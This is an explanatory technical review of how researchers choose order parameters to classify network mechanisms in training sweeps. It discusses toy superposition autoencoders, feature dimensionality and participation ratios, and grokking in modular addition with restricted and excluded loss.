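# Choosing order parameters that classify mechanisms in training-condition sweeps

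## What does it mean to sort trained networks into phases?

How a neural network turns out depends partly on settings chosen before training, such as how much data to use, how often each input feature appears in it, and how strongly to penalise large weights (weight decay). A training-condition sweep is a set of training runs that differ only in one or a few of these settings. Some researchers use sweeps to study a network's mechanism, the internal computation that produces its output. Test scores alone don't identify the mechanism, because two networks can score the same while computing their answers in quite different ways.

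Researchers usually report such a sweep by sorting the trained networks into phases. A phase is a region of training conditions whose networks all get the same label, and a phase diagram maps these regions, just as a chart of temperature and pressure shows where water is ice, liquid or vapour. To assign the labels, researchers measure a number on each trained network, called the order parameter, and usually compare it with a cut-off. A phase diagram therefore supports claims about mechanism only to the extent that the order parameter tracks mechanism.

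### Two small test beds

Two toy problems recur in this literature, because both are small enough that researchers can check a measurement against the weights themselves.

One is an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input through a narrow layer and then rebuilds it. In the version of Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, the input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, the features. Each feature equals zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A weight matrix $W$ compresses the list to $m$ hidden numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and the network rebuilds the input as

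$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b),$$

where $b$ is a list of learned offsets and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W$ is the direction in the hidden layer that stands for one feature. With five features of unequal importance and two hidden dimensions, the outcome depends on sparsity. When the features are dense, the network gives the two most important ones directions at right angles and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity it keeps four features, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions, and at 90% it keeps all five, as a pentagon. Storing more features than there are dimensions, in directions that are not at right angles, is called superposition. It pays because sparse features seldom occur together, so their overlap seldom causes an error.

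The other test bed is modular addition, where the task is to add $a$ and $b$ and keep the remainder after dividing by $p$, as hours wrap around on a clock. The network trains on some of the $p^2$ possible pairs and is tested on the rest. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, points out that two very different solutions fit the training pairs perfectly, a lookup table and the rule itself. With $p = 5$, a table that stores 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2 has no entry for 2 + 4, whereas the rule gives 1. Numbers modulo $p$ sit on a circle and addition is rotation, so a network can represent the rule compactly by encoding each number as sines and cosines at a few frequencies and combining them with the formula for $\cos(\alpha + \beta)$. Researchers can look for those sines and cosines in the weights.

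Networks on this task often show grokking, or delayed generalisation. Training accuracy gets close to 100% early, but test accuracy stays poor for a long time before climbing. Zhao measures the delay as a ratio, dividing the step at which test accuracy passes a chosen level by the step at which training accuracy passed the same level.

### A sweep, step by step

An experimenter starts a sweep by choosing a control parameter, the setting to vary. In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) varied the learning rate (how large a change each training step makes) and the weight decay of the decoder, the part of the network that turns the internal vectors for $a$ and $b$ into an answer. In one version, the task was to add two numbers from 0 to 9. They trained on 45 of the 55 distinct pairs and held out the other 10 for validation.

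The next step is to train a network at every point of the grid, preferably several times with different seeds. A seed is the random number that fixes a run's initial weights, and sometimes its data order or data split as well. With only one run per point, we can't separate the effect of the setting from the effect of the seed. For one of their maps, Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks per point, discarded the one with the highest loss (the error that training reduces) and averaged over the rest. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, trained fifty per condition. But if half the networks at a point do one thing and half do another, their average is an intermediate value that describes none of them.

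Then the researchers measure something on each network and apply a cut-off. Liu and colleagues recorded how many steps each run took to pass 90% accuracy on the training pairs and on the validation pairs, then assigned one of four labels. They labeled a run "confusion" if it did not pass 90% on the training pairs within 100,000 steps, and "memorization" if it passed on the training pairs in that time but not on the validation pairs. If a run passed on both, they labeled it "comprehension" when the gap between the two was under 1,000 steps and "grokking" when it was longer.

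The last step is to colour the grid by label. In the resulting maps, grokking lies between comprehension and memorization. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that grokking comes from badly tuned settings.

The map of performance is clear and useful. All four labels are based on accuracies and step counts, even "comprehension", which sounds like a claim about the inside of the network. The paper reports that networks in both the comprehension and grokking regions form well-structured internal representations. The border between those two regions separates networks that learn quickly from those that learn slowly, and the networks on either side may well compute the same thing.

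### What the physics words mean

A magnet illustrates most of the vocabulary. In iron at room temperature, the atoms' magnetic moments, or spins, tend to line up, which gives the metal a magnetisation. As the iron warms, the alignment weakens, and the magnetisation falls to zero at a critical temperature and remains zero above it. Temperature is the control parameter, magnetisation is the order parameter, and the magnetised and unmagnetised states are the phases.

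*More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (Kadanoff, 2009) describes two basic kinds of phase transition. In a first-order transition, the order parameter jumps from one value to another. In a continuous transition, it varies without jumping, but the way it varies changes abruptly at one point. A magnet can undergo both. Warming it past its critical temperature causes a continuous transition, because the magnetisation shrinks all the way to zero and stays there. Reversing an external magnetic field while the magnet is below that temperature causes a first-order transition, because the magnetisation flips sign as the field passes through zero, without shrinking first.

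Kadanoff also stresses that, strictly speaking, no finite system has a phase transition, which causes trouble for anyone who borrows these terms. The bulk properties of a finite magnet follow from a finite sum of exponentials, one for each arrangement of the spins, and such a sum is smooth. A small magnet therefore shows a rounded change, which gets steeper as the number of atoms grows, and only an infinite magnet would show a true jump. A lump of iron has so many atoms that the rounding is too small to measure, but a network in a sweep may have a hidden layer of only two dimensions, where the rounding could be significant.

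A sharp transition is a change that becomes discontinuous, or singular in a gentler way such as a kink, as the system grows without limit. A crossover is a change that stays gradual however large the system becomes. The two can look the same at any one size, which is why Bi and colleagues object to the habit of declaring a phase transition from a steep curve at a single size. The remedy is to repeat the measurement on larger systems.

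Not all writers on neural networks use these words this strictly. Elhage and colleagues say in a footnote that by "phase change" they mean any discontinuous change, rather than specifically one that arises in the limit of infinite size. They had some reason to use the term this way. For two features and a single hidden dimension, they calculated the loss of three arrangements: keeping only the first feature, keeping only the second, or storing both in opposite directions. The best arrangement switches abruptly where two of the loss curves cross. But this discontinuity is in the exact optimum, which a trained network only approximates.

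In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) use "phase" in a sense closer to that of physics. They trained the same kind of autoencoder on 10,000 equally important features, with wider and wider hidden layers. In a narrow layer, only some features get a vector of appreciable length, even though all are statistically alike. As the width grows, the fraction of features with such a vector rises to 1 without a jump, so the transition is continuous. They add that the transition is strictly sharp only in a limit where the width and the number of features active at once are both large, yet far smaller than the total number of features.

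### Training time, training conditions and system size

A plot of a sudden change can have training time, a training condition, or system size on its horizontal axis. Training time is the number of steps within one run. Training conditions vary between runs, so a plot against one of them compares finished networks. System size is whatever researchers increase to test whether a transition sharpens. The grokking study by Bi and colleagues covers all three. They logged each run every 25 steps up to step 40,000, varied the share of all pairs used for training over ten values, and repeated the sweep for 13 primes $p$, which served as the system size. With fifty seeds per condition, that makes 6,500 runs for addition alone.

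We can't infer from a jump along one of these axes whether there is a jump along either of the others. Suppose every run in a weight-decay sweep groks, some at step 5,000 and some at step 50,000, and all end with the same algorithm. Then each run has a jump in time, but the mechanism does not change across conditions. Or suppose the loss falls smoothly in every run, but networks below a certain weight decay end with a lookup table and networks above it end with the rule. Then the jump is across conditions, and no training curve shows it. We also can't tell from either case whether the change would get steeper at a larger $p$.

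Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, distinguish jumps during training from transitions in the Bayesian posterior, the probability distribution over weights given the data. They trained an autoencoder with two hidden dimensions and saw the loss plateau, then drop suddenly as the feature directions rearranged themselves, for example from one polygon to another. They showed that the posterior also shifts from one polygon to another as the number of training samples grows. They then hypothesized that a posterior transition underlies each jump in training, and supported this with experiments, so the two are not the same by definition. They did not study transitions that appear when one varies a setting in the prior or the data distribution, which is the kind a sparsity sweep would produce.

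The axes can also depend on one another. In Liu and colleagues' scheme, "memorization" means that validation accuracy did not pass 90% within 100,000 steps. A run that would have generalised at step 150,000 also gets this label, so part of the border between grokking and memorization depends on when the experimenters stopped training.

No quantity is inherently a control parameter or a measure of system size. Guo and colleagues use width as the control parameter, while other studies increase it as the system size. Bi and colleagues argue against using width as the system size for grokking, because a wider network is a different class of model, whereas a larger $p$ gives a bigger version of the same task. They concede that if the network is held fixed, a large enough $p$ would eventually reach the network's capacity.

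### What a classifying order parameter has to do

Zhao defines an order parameter as a single number, computed from the network's weights, that is small in one regime and large in another. For example, it might be near 0 for a network that memorises and near 1 for one that has the structured rule. This definition includes test accuracy, which is also low for memorising networks and high for networks that have the rule. Zhao therefore warns that an order parameter is most convincing when it is a different measure from the score it is supposed to explain. A transition that appears only in test accuracy may come from the benchmark.

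For the purpose of classifying mechanisms, it helps to spell out four demands:

1. The order parameter separates the candidate mechanisms.
2. Researchers can compute it for every run.
3. It means the same thing at every setting in the sweep.
4. It is not the performance it is meant to explain.

Separation is difficult because a number can change when something inside the network changes without identifying what changed. Bi and colleagues' order parameter compares how much of the variation in a network's internal activity lies in its five strongest directions with how much lies in all the others. It rises when the activity condenses into a few directions, and it needs no prior theory of the task. But two different algorithms could both produce such concentrated activity, and Bi and colleagues say they did not introduce the measure as a classifier of phases. They also considered measuring the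 strength of particular frequencies, which is closer to the mechanism, but decided against it because it requires a task-specific basis and a more explicit account of the circuit.

That trade-off affects the requirement that an order parameter have a value for every run. Nobody can analyse each network by hand in a sweep of thousands, and some quantities are undefined for part of the map. For example, a run that never generalises has no grokking delay.

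An order parameter's meaning can easily change when the control parameter alters the task. Elhage and colleagues warn against comparing the autoencoder's loss across sparsities, because sparser features change the task, and the losses then measure performance on different problems. In the formulas of Guo and colleagues, a feature that the network ignores adds to the loss roughly in proportion to how often it is active. Halving that frequency therefore roughly halves the feature's contribution, even though the network still ignores it.

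Classifying networks without using performance avoids circular explanations. If accuracy decides which networks count as having the rule, we cannot then explain why they generalise by saying that they have the rule. Accuracy also counts each answer as either right or wrong, so it can make gradual progress look like a jump.

Liu and colleagues devised a measure that avoids this circularity, although they did not use it to label their phase diagrams. In a network that has the structure of addition, the vectors for 5 and 9 have the same sum as the vectors for 6 and 8, so the four points form a parallelogram. Their representation quality index is the share of all such parallelograms that the network's vectors form, within a small tolerance. The calculation does not use accuracy. Evenly spaced points on a line score 1, and random points score about 0. However, the index relies on straight-line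 distance, and they acknowledge that a decoder can treat points that are far apart as equivalent. A network could then have the structure it needs and still get a low score.

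## What do features per dimension reveal about superposition?

For the toy autoencoder, the usual order parameter is a count of the features a network has stored, relative to the room it has for them. The network rebuilds $n$ sparse features from $m$ hidden dimensions, and training lowers a weighted squared error,

$$L=\sum_x\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-x_i')^2,$$

where the importance $I_i$ sets how heavily an error on feature $i$ counts. A count of stored features needs only the weights. Researchers can therefore compute it for every network in a sweep, and unlike the loss, it does not shift merely because the inputs have become sparser.

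### Counting stored features

The column $W_i$ of the weight matrix, which stands for feature $i$, usually has a length close to 1 if the network stores the feature and close to 0 if it ignores it. Elhage and colleagues therefore add up the squared lengths:

$$\|W\|_F^2=\sum_i\|W_i\|^2.$$

The squared Frobenius norm of $W$, $\|W\|_F^2$, roughly equals the number of stored features. Dividing the number of hidden dimensions, $m$, by this norm gives the dimensions per feature, $D^*=m/\|W\|_F^2$. The inverse, $\|W\|_F^2/m$, is the number of features per dimension.

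"Toy Models of Superposition" measures $D^*$, the number of hidden dimensions per stored feature, in a sweep with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions, where only the sparsity varies. $D^*$ falls as the features get sparser, but the curve is flat at 1 and at 1/2, where the model stores about 30 and about 60 features. The weights on the lower plateau contain antipodal pairs, in which two features share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions.

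To see how much room a single feature gets, they defined its dimensionality,

$$D_i=\frac{\|W_i\|^2}{\sum_j(u_i\cdot W_j)^2},$$

with $u_i$ standing for $W_i$ rescaled to length 1. The numerator measures how strongly the network represents the feature. The denominator measures how much all the features, including $i$ itself, lie along its direction. Take an antipodal pair with $W_1=1$ and $W_2=-1$. The numerator for the first feature is 1 and the denominator is $1^2+(-1)^2=2$, so $D_1=1/2$, and the second feature gets the same. A feature with a dimension to itself has $D_i=1$, and a feature that the network ignores has $D_i=0$.

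The same sweep has many more plateaus when plotted feature by feature. The values cluster at 3/4 (tetrahedra), 2/3 (triangles), 1/2 (antipodal pairs), 2/5 (pentagons) and 3/8 (square antiprisms, like cubes with one face twisted). Elhage and colleagues compare this to ice, which has several crystal forms. On this view, superposition is a family of phases, so "in superposition" is too coarse a label for a mechanism.

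Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) call the same quantity capacity in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*. They prove that the capacities of all features sum to at most the number of dimensions, a bound that can be used to check published phase diagrams.

### What an average can hide

$D^*$ is an average, so quite different networks can have the same value. The table lists four ways to fill 30 dimensions when 400 features are available and every stored feature has length 1.

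| Arrangement | Stored | Missing | $D^*$ | $D_i$ of the stored features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 dedicated features and 15 antipodal pairs | 45 | 355 | 2/3 | 1 for 15 features, 1/2 for 30 |
| 15 triangles | 45 | 355 | 2/3 | 2/3 for all |
| 30 antipodal pairs | 60 | 340 | 1/2 | 1/2 for all |
| 10 dedicated features and 10 pentagons | 60 | 340 | 1/2 | 1 for 10 features, 2/5 for 50 |

In the first row, the average is 2/3 although no feature has that dimensionality. In the last row, $D^*$ equals 1/2 with no antipodal pairs. So the plateau at 1/2 did not by itself show that the features were in pairs, and establishing that required looking at the weights.

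The plateau at 1 is also ambiguous, because two different arrangements give $D^* = 1$. The network could give 30 features a dimension each and leave out the other 370. But when the features are dense and equally important, nothing favours individual features over mixtures of them, so the network can keep any 30-dimensional subspace of its input. Each feature may then have a short vector, with a squared length of 0.075 on average, and no dimension to itself.

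The count also assumes that stored features have length 1. Chen and colleagues calculated the best lengths for two hidden dimensions in the limit where only one feature is active at a time: 1 for a square, 1.17 for a pentagon and 1.32 for a hexagon. The longer vectors make up for negative offsets, which filter out small false activations. The hexagon's squared lengths add up to about 10.5, so $D^*$ is 0.19 instead of the 0.33 expected when six features share two dimensions. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) object more generally, in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, that multiplying all the weights by a constant changes the count. This scaling leaves $D_i$ unchanged, because its numerator and denominator change by the same factor.

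A recent replication shows that this protection depends on the unit vector in the denominator. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained networks with 20 hidden dimensions and between 20 and 160 equally important features, at seven sparsities and with three seeds per setting. Bal called a feature dedicated if $D_i$ was above 0.9, superposed if it was between 0.1 and 0.9, and possibly missing if it was lower. But the formula in the paper has $W_i$ in place of the unit vector $u_i$, which divides $D_i$ by the feature's squared length. If the network keeps a 20-dimensional projection of dense inputs, this version gives 1 for every feature, however short its vector. Bal's diagram accordingly shows all 160 features as dedicated at zero sparsity, which is impossible in a 20-dimensional layer because the capacities can add up to at most 20.

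The other end of Bal's map has a related problem. With 160 features at 99% sparsity, Bal found values near 0.08, below the 0.1 cut-off, which would mark every feature as possibly missing. Bal sensibly checked the squared lengths, found that they averaged 1.40, and concluded that the network stored all 160 features in a regime of "diffuse sharing". With the unit vector restored, though, the dimensionality is about $0.08\times1.40=0.11$, just inside the superposed class. Even with the right formula, a fixed cut-off would be unreliable. If 400 features shared 30 dimensions equally, each would have $D_i=0.075$, and the same cut-off would mark them all as possibly missing.

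Bal's most useful result may be a control with 20 features in 20 dimensions, where no features need to share a dimension. At 99% sparsity, about 82% of the features still counted as superposed after 1,500 training steps, but after 8,000 steps every feature had its own dimension. Rare features appear in few training batches, so the network learns them slowly. A sparsity sweep with a fixed number of steps therefore varies both sparsity and how close each network is to convergence.

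### Two features in one dimension

The case for a sharp boundary is easiest to examine in the smallest version of the model, with two equally important features and one hidden dimension. Let $p=1-S$ be the chance that a feature is active, and let active features take values uniformly between 0 and 1.

One option is to ignore the second feature, with $W=[1,0]$. The network then rebuilds the first feature perfectly. For the second it can output only a constant, and the best constant is the feature's mean, $p/2$. The expected squared error is the variance of the feature,

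$$\frac{p}{3}-\left(\frac{p}{2}\right)^2=\frac{p}{3}-\frac{p^2}{4}.$$

The other option is an antipodal pair, with $W=[1,-1]$ and zero offsets. The two outputs are $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$. If at most one feature is active, both outputs are correct. If both are active, which happens with probability $p^2$, the output for the larger feature is too low by the value of the smaller feature, and the output for the smaller feature is zero, so both errors equal the smaller value. The square of the smaller of two uniform random numbers is 1/6 on average, so the expected loss is $p^2\times2\times\frac16=p^2/3$.

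The two losses are equal when

$$\frac{p}{3}-\frac{p^2}{4}=\frac{p^2}{3},\qquad\text{that is, when } p=\frac47.$$

The antipodal pair has the lower loss when $p < 4/7$, or sparsity is above about 43%, and ignoring one feature has the lower loss when $p > 4/7$. The lower of the two losses is continuous at $p = 4/7$, but its slope falls abruptly from 8/21 to 1/21 as $p$ rises. The better arrangement changes from storing two features to storing one, so $D^*$ jumps from 1/2 to 1.

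This kink can occur in a finite system. A finite magnet has no such kink because summing over its arrangements smooths it out. Here we instead pick the arrangement with the lower loss, and the lower of two smooth curves can have a corner where they cross. Elhage and colleagues call this a first-order phase change, using the term loosely for any discontinuous change.

But the calculation compares only two solutions, and both can be improved. The antipodal pair improves with a small positive offset. When both features are active, the output for the larger one is too low, so raising that output helps in proportion to the offset, while the harm on other inputs grows only with the offset's square. The solution that ignores one feature can be improved by tilting the weights slightly towards that feature and adjusting the offsets. The true optimum may therefore switch at a value other than 4/7.

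In a comment published with the toy-model paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly for all weights, leaving out the offsets. In part of the map, the best weights change smoothly with sparsity. He thinks this explains why the trained map looks blurry near the point where its three regions meet. He also found a solution that the original list omitted, in which both weights are about $1/\sqrt2$ with the same sign. The network then stores roughly the sum of the two features, so they can't be recovered separately. This solution occurs when sparsity is low and both features are important, and the switch between it and the antipodal pair does appear to be discontinuous.

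McGrath's extra solution exposes a weakness of $D_i$. With both weights at $1/\sqrt2$, the numerator is 1/2 and the denominator is 1, so each feature has a dimensionality of 1/2, exactly as in an antipodal pair. The formula squares the overlaps and so discards their signs, but the network's behaviour depends on those signs. In an antipodal pair, one active feature pushes the other's output below zero, and the ReLU removes the error. When the weights have the same sign, it pushes the other's output up, and the error remains. $D^*$ separates these two cases (it is 1/2 for the pair and 1 for the sum), but as the table showed, it confuses others. The matrix $W^{\top}W$ is safer to inspect because it holds every overlap with its sign. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) makes a similar distinction between dimensionality and shape from theory. In the solutions it analyses, a feature's length and one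 scale of the weight matrix determine the feature's dimensionality, but identifying the shape takes a separate classification step.

A penalty on large weights also moves the boundary. The blog post *Superposition, Phase Diagrams, and Regularization* adds $\lambda$ times the sum of squared weights to the loss and drops the offsets. With equal importance, the loss is then $\lambda+p/3$ for storing only one feature, $2\lambda+p^2/3$ for storing both as an antipodal pair, and $2p/3$ for storing neither. Without a penalty, the pair has the lowest loss at every $p$ below 1. At $\lambda=0.05$, the loss is lowest for storing neither feature below $p=0.15$, one feature from there to about 0.18, the pair up to about 0.82, and one feature again above that. Once $\lambda$ exceeds 1/12, the pair never has the lowest loss. So even the order of the phases along the sparsity axis depends on $\lambda$, which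 the axis does not show.

### From the best solution to the trained one

All of these curves describe minima of a loss, and training does not always reach the lowest one. McGrath noted that near a transition, training can reach the best minimum from far fewer starting points than a worse one. Because of this problem, Elhage and colleagues had to train each network with five features in two dimensions several times and keep the best run. Their two-feature map averages runs at each point, so it could hide a mix of two solutions (a later section covers settings with several solutions).

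Chen and colleagues give a clear example of the gap. With six features in two dimensions, a hexagon has a loss of 0.048 and a pentagon 0.069. In samples from the Bayesian posterior, the probability shifted from pentagons to hexagons between 600 and 700 training samples, close to the theoretical prediction of about 600. They then trained networks with ordinary gradient steps on 1,000 samples, which is past that point. Some networks changed from a four-sided figure to a pentagon, but none were observed changing from a pentagon to a hexagon. That transition may have a low probability at each step. A phase diagram of optimal solutions would still show hexagons where these runs ended in other shapes.

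Dimensionality doesn't have to jump either, even at the optimum. Scherlis and colleagues exactly solved a different toy task, in which a network with too few neurons has to compute a weighted sum of squared features. The solution depends on the features' kurtosis, which measures how much of their variation comes from rare large values and rises with sparsity. At a kurtosis of 3 or less, every feature gets either a full dimension or nothing. Above 3, features can share dimensions, and capacity changes continuously with importance. For six features in three dimensions and a kurtosis of 9, their formula gives a feature no capacity until its importance reaches about 0.36 times that of the others. Its capacity then rises continuously to 1/2 at equal importance and 1 at about 1.82 times, with an abrupt change in slope at each end of this range.

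Architecture also affects the phase map. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) repeated the map for networks divided into several parts, called experts. With three features and one hidden dimension per expert, there was no clear phase change outside sparsities of 0.5 to 0.7, and the pattern within that range was mixed.

### Sweeps over the data

Elhage and colleagues drew fresh inputs throughout training. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) instead trained the same kind of network on a fixed set of $T$ examples and varied $T$. They used 10,000 features, a sparsity of 99.9% and mostly two hidden dimensions, and rescaled every input to length 1.

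With small training sets, the network stores individual examples. The feature vectors form a shapeless scatter and their dimensionalities $D_i$ are all small, so someone who looked only at $D_i$ might conclude that the network had learned almost nothing. Henighan and colleagues applied the same formula to the training examples, replacing $W_i$ with the hidden vector $h_i=WX_i$ of example $i$. The $T$ examples formed a regular polygon, each with a dimensionality of $2/T$. With large training sets, five features form a pentagon and the network largely fails to represent the rest. At intermediate sizes, neither description fits well.

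Using both measures classifies the regimes better than using either alone, because a low value of one only rules out a regime, while a high value of the other identifies the regime that replaced it. The values still need careful interpretation. The five pentagon features, for example, fall noticeably short of the expected 2/5, which Henighan and colleagues attribute to the other 9,995 features, whose tiny overlaps add up in the denominator.

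Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher who repeated the experiment for a comment on the paper, found the same three regimes, but the pentagon regime began at about 20,000 examples instead of 5,000. Neither side could explain the difference. Jermyn then found that changing the sparsity moved the start of the pentagon regime, but changing the weight decay did not. For networks with two hidden dimensions, the curves for different sparsities lined up when he plotted them against the expected number of times each feature occurs in the training set, with the switch at roughly ten occurrences. The curves lined up less well for networks with more hidden dimensions.

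Features in real data also differ in how often they occur. Jain (2024), in *Effects of Non-Uniform Sparsity on Superposition in Toy Models*, gave five features different sparsities and ran eight seeds for each of four patterns. No network with two hidden dimensions stored all five features, and many stored about three. With 80 features and 20 dimensions, Jain reports a Frobenius norm of 7.55 for uniform sparsity and between 4.98 and 6.6 for the uneven patterns. These look like norms before squaring. If so, squaring them gives about 57 features for uniform sparsity and 25 to 44 for the uneven patterns. The comparison does not hold average sparsity fixed, so some of the difference may come from the overall level of sparsity rather than its unevenness.

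Jain also found, to his surprise, that when all features were equally important, the networks dropped the most frequent ones. Guo and colleagues found the opposite in much larger autoencoders, where frequent features were the most likely to get a vector. The two results may not conflict, because Guo and colleagues studied only inputs with a tiny fraction of features active, whereas Jain's patterns mix sparse and dense features. A reader of Jain's post suggested that dense features take up too much room to be worth storing. Nobody has tested that explanation there, and a count of features could not settle it because it doesn't show which features the network kept.

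### Counting by a cut-off on length

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) measure the fraction of features a network represents, counting a feature as represented if its vector is longer than 1/2. They trained networks with $n = 1{,}000$ features and $m = 10$ to $100$ hidden dimensions while varying the weight decay. The vector lengths clustered near 0 and 1, so the exact cut-off mattered little. The represented fraction was around $m/n$, or about one feature per dimension, with strong weight decay and approached 1 with weak or negative weight decay. They describe this change as smooth.

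A count above $m$ is good evidence of superposition, because more than $m$ vectors cannot all be at right angles in $m$ dimensions. A count of $m$ or less is weak evidence either way, since a network could store a few features in overlapping directions and leave some of its capacity unused. The measure also stops being informative once every feature passes the cut-off, because the represented fraction is then always 1. In that regime, Liu, Liu and Gore found that about $m^2/2$ features were longer than 1 and the rest were shorter, a split that the represented fraction cannot detect.

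There is a more basic difficulty with this sweep. Ordinary weight decay shrinks all weights. The negative setting that Liu, Liu and Gore use does not simply enlarge them, but pushes every feature vector towards length 1. The control parameter thus acts directly on the quantity that the order parameter measures, and a high count at negative weight decay is partly built in. What makes their two regimes convincing is separate evidence from the loss. Where the count is low, the loss closely follows the total frequency of the features that the network left out. Where it is high, that explanation predicts almost no loss, yet the loss remains and falls roughly as $1/m$ for a wide range of feature frequencies, as one would expect if it came from overlaps. (Whether the norm of all the weights together can identify a mechanism in grokking is a question for a later section.)

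Without a gap in the lengths, a cut-off can exaggerate a change. Suppose half the features have length 1 and the other half grow from 0.4 to 0.6. The fraction longer than 1/2 doubles from 0.5 to 1, while the squared Frobenius norm divided by $n$ rises only from 0.58 to 0.68.

Guo and colleagues avoid a cut-off by using the participation ratio,

$$r=\frac{\left(\sum_i\|W_i\|^2\right)^2}{\sum_i\|W_i\|^4},$$

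which equals $k$ when $k$ features have the same length and the rest have none. In the example above, $r/n$ goes from 0.66 to 0.82. Rescaling all the weights does not affect it. The fraction $r/n$ is the order parameter for their continuous transition, and the critical width at which it reaches 1 grows roughly in proportion to $\bar E\log(n/\bar E)$, where $\bar E$ is the average number of active features.

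They had good reason not to use features per dimension, $r/m$. In their sweep $r$ is larger than $m$ at every width, so the networks on both sides of the transition use superposition. As the layer gets wider, $r/m$ rises, peaks near the transition, and then falls, because once the network represents every feature, extra width increases $m$ but not $r$. A narrow network that leaves out many features can therefore have the same $r/m$ as a wide one that represents them all.

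All these measures require a list of the true features, which exists only for synthetic data. For other networks, Bereska and colleagues first train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. They then compute each direction's share $q_i$ of the total activity and take $F=e^{H}$, where $H=-\sum_i q_i\log q_i$ is the entropy of the shares. $F$ is an effective number of features, and dividing it by the number of neurons gives features per neuron. In toy models, where the true amount of superposition is known, the measure correlates with it at 0.94. But it weights features by activity, so two equally active features count as 2, while two with shares of 90% and 10% count as about 1.4. In a sweep that changes how often features occur, $F$ could therefore change even if the network stored the same features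 in the same directions.

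## What do restricted and excluded loss reveal about a circuit?

Counting features measures how much a network has stored, but not what it computes. Researchers know in detail one algorithm that networks learn for modular addition, so they can delete that algorithm's contribution from a network's output and measure how much performance drops. Restricted loss and excluded loss both use this kind of deletion to test for a circuit, the part of a network that carries out a particular computation.

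### The Fourier circuit

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer, a tiny version of the architecture behind language models, to add modulo 113. It trained on 30% of the $113^2$ pairs for 40,000 epochs, with weight decay. (An epoch is one pass through the training data, and here also a single training step.) They then worked out from the weights how the finished network adds:

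1. The embedding, the layer that turns each input number into a vector, places $a$ on several circles. On the circle with frequency $k$, $a$ sits at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k=2\pi k/113$, so the vector contains $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$. The same happens to $b$.
2. The middle layers multiply these values and combine the products. The product of the two cosines minus the product of the two sines equals $\cos(w_k(a+b))$, and a similar combination gives the sine. Together they fix the angle of the sum.
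3. For each possible answer $c$, the output layer computes $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is correct. Adding these cosines over the frequencies gives the logit of $c$, its score as an answer.

Of the 56 possible frequencies, this network relies on only five, which Nanda and colleagues call the key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single frequency would leave near-ties between the correct answer and some wrong ones. At $k=14$, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct answer. At $k=35$, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two waves separates it from the correct answer.

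Several checks support this account. A weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95% of the variance in the logits. For 433 of the 512 neurons in the last hidden layer, sines and cosines of a single frequency explain over 85% of the variance in activity. Deleting any key frequency from the logits raised the loss sharply, while keeping only the key frequencies lowered it by 70%, so the rest of the output was slightly hindering performance.

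### Deleting frequencies from the output

Both measures begin with the network's logits for all $113^2$ input pairs $(a, b)$. A two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites these logits as a sum of waves in $a$ and $b$.

Nanda and colleagues compute the restricted loss by deleting everything except the constant term and the waves in $a+b$ at the key frequencies, which tests whether the circuit can do the task alone. They do not specify in their definition which pairs to use, but Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, use test pairs when they adapt the measure to another task. Test pairs make sense because the aim is to detect a rule that generalises.

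Nanda and colleagues compute excluded loss on the training pairs after deleting only the key frequencies. This tests whether the rest of the network can still produce the training answers.

A lookup table's output should be spread thinly over all frequencies. Deleting five of them barely changes the output, so the excluded loss stays low. Keeping only those five removes almost all of the output, so the restricted loss is close to that of guessing, $\ln 113\approx4.7$. A network that relies on the circuit should show the opposite pattern. In four further seeds, keeping only the key frequencies reduced the loss from about $2\times10^{-7}$ to about $6\times10^{-8}$, and deleting them raised it to between 6.5 and 11, which is worse than guessing.

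### Three stages in one run

Nanda and colleagues followed both measures through the original run and divided it into three stages.

| Stage | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | rises | starts to fall | stays flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

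Test accuracy jumps during cleanup, after the circuit has formed. Before cleanup, the memorising part of the network also contributes to the output on unseen pairs and obscures the circuit's output. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the key frequencies, accuracy improved earlier than in the full network.

Training loss is flat during circuit formation, but the rise in excluded loss shows that the source of the correct answers is changing. The sum of squared weights falls during this stage and drops more steeply during cleanup, which suggests that weight decay drives both stages. In a run without weight decay, the excluded loss did not rise and the network did not grok.

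The four other seeds went through the same stages. All finished memorising at around epoch 1,400, but the lengths of circuit formation and cleanup varied across seeds. Two runs with the same settings could therefore be in different stages when stopped at the same epoch.

The order of events also varies between set-ups. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer network on 75% of the pairs modulo 23. They also describe three stages, but only the first is memorisation. In the second, the test loss already drops sharply while the weights are still growing. In the third, from about step 10,000, weight decay dominates and slowly pushes test accuracy towards 100%.

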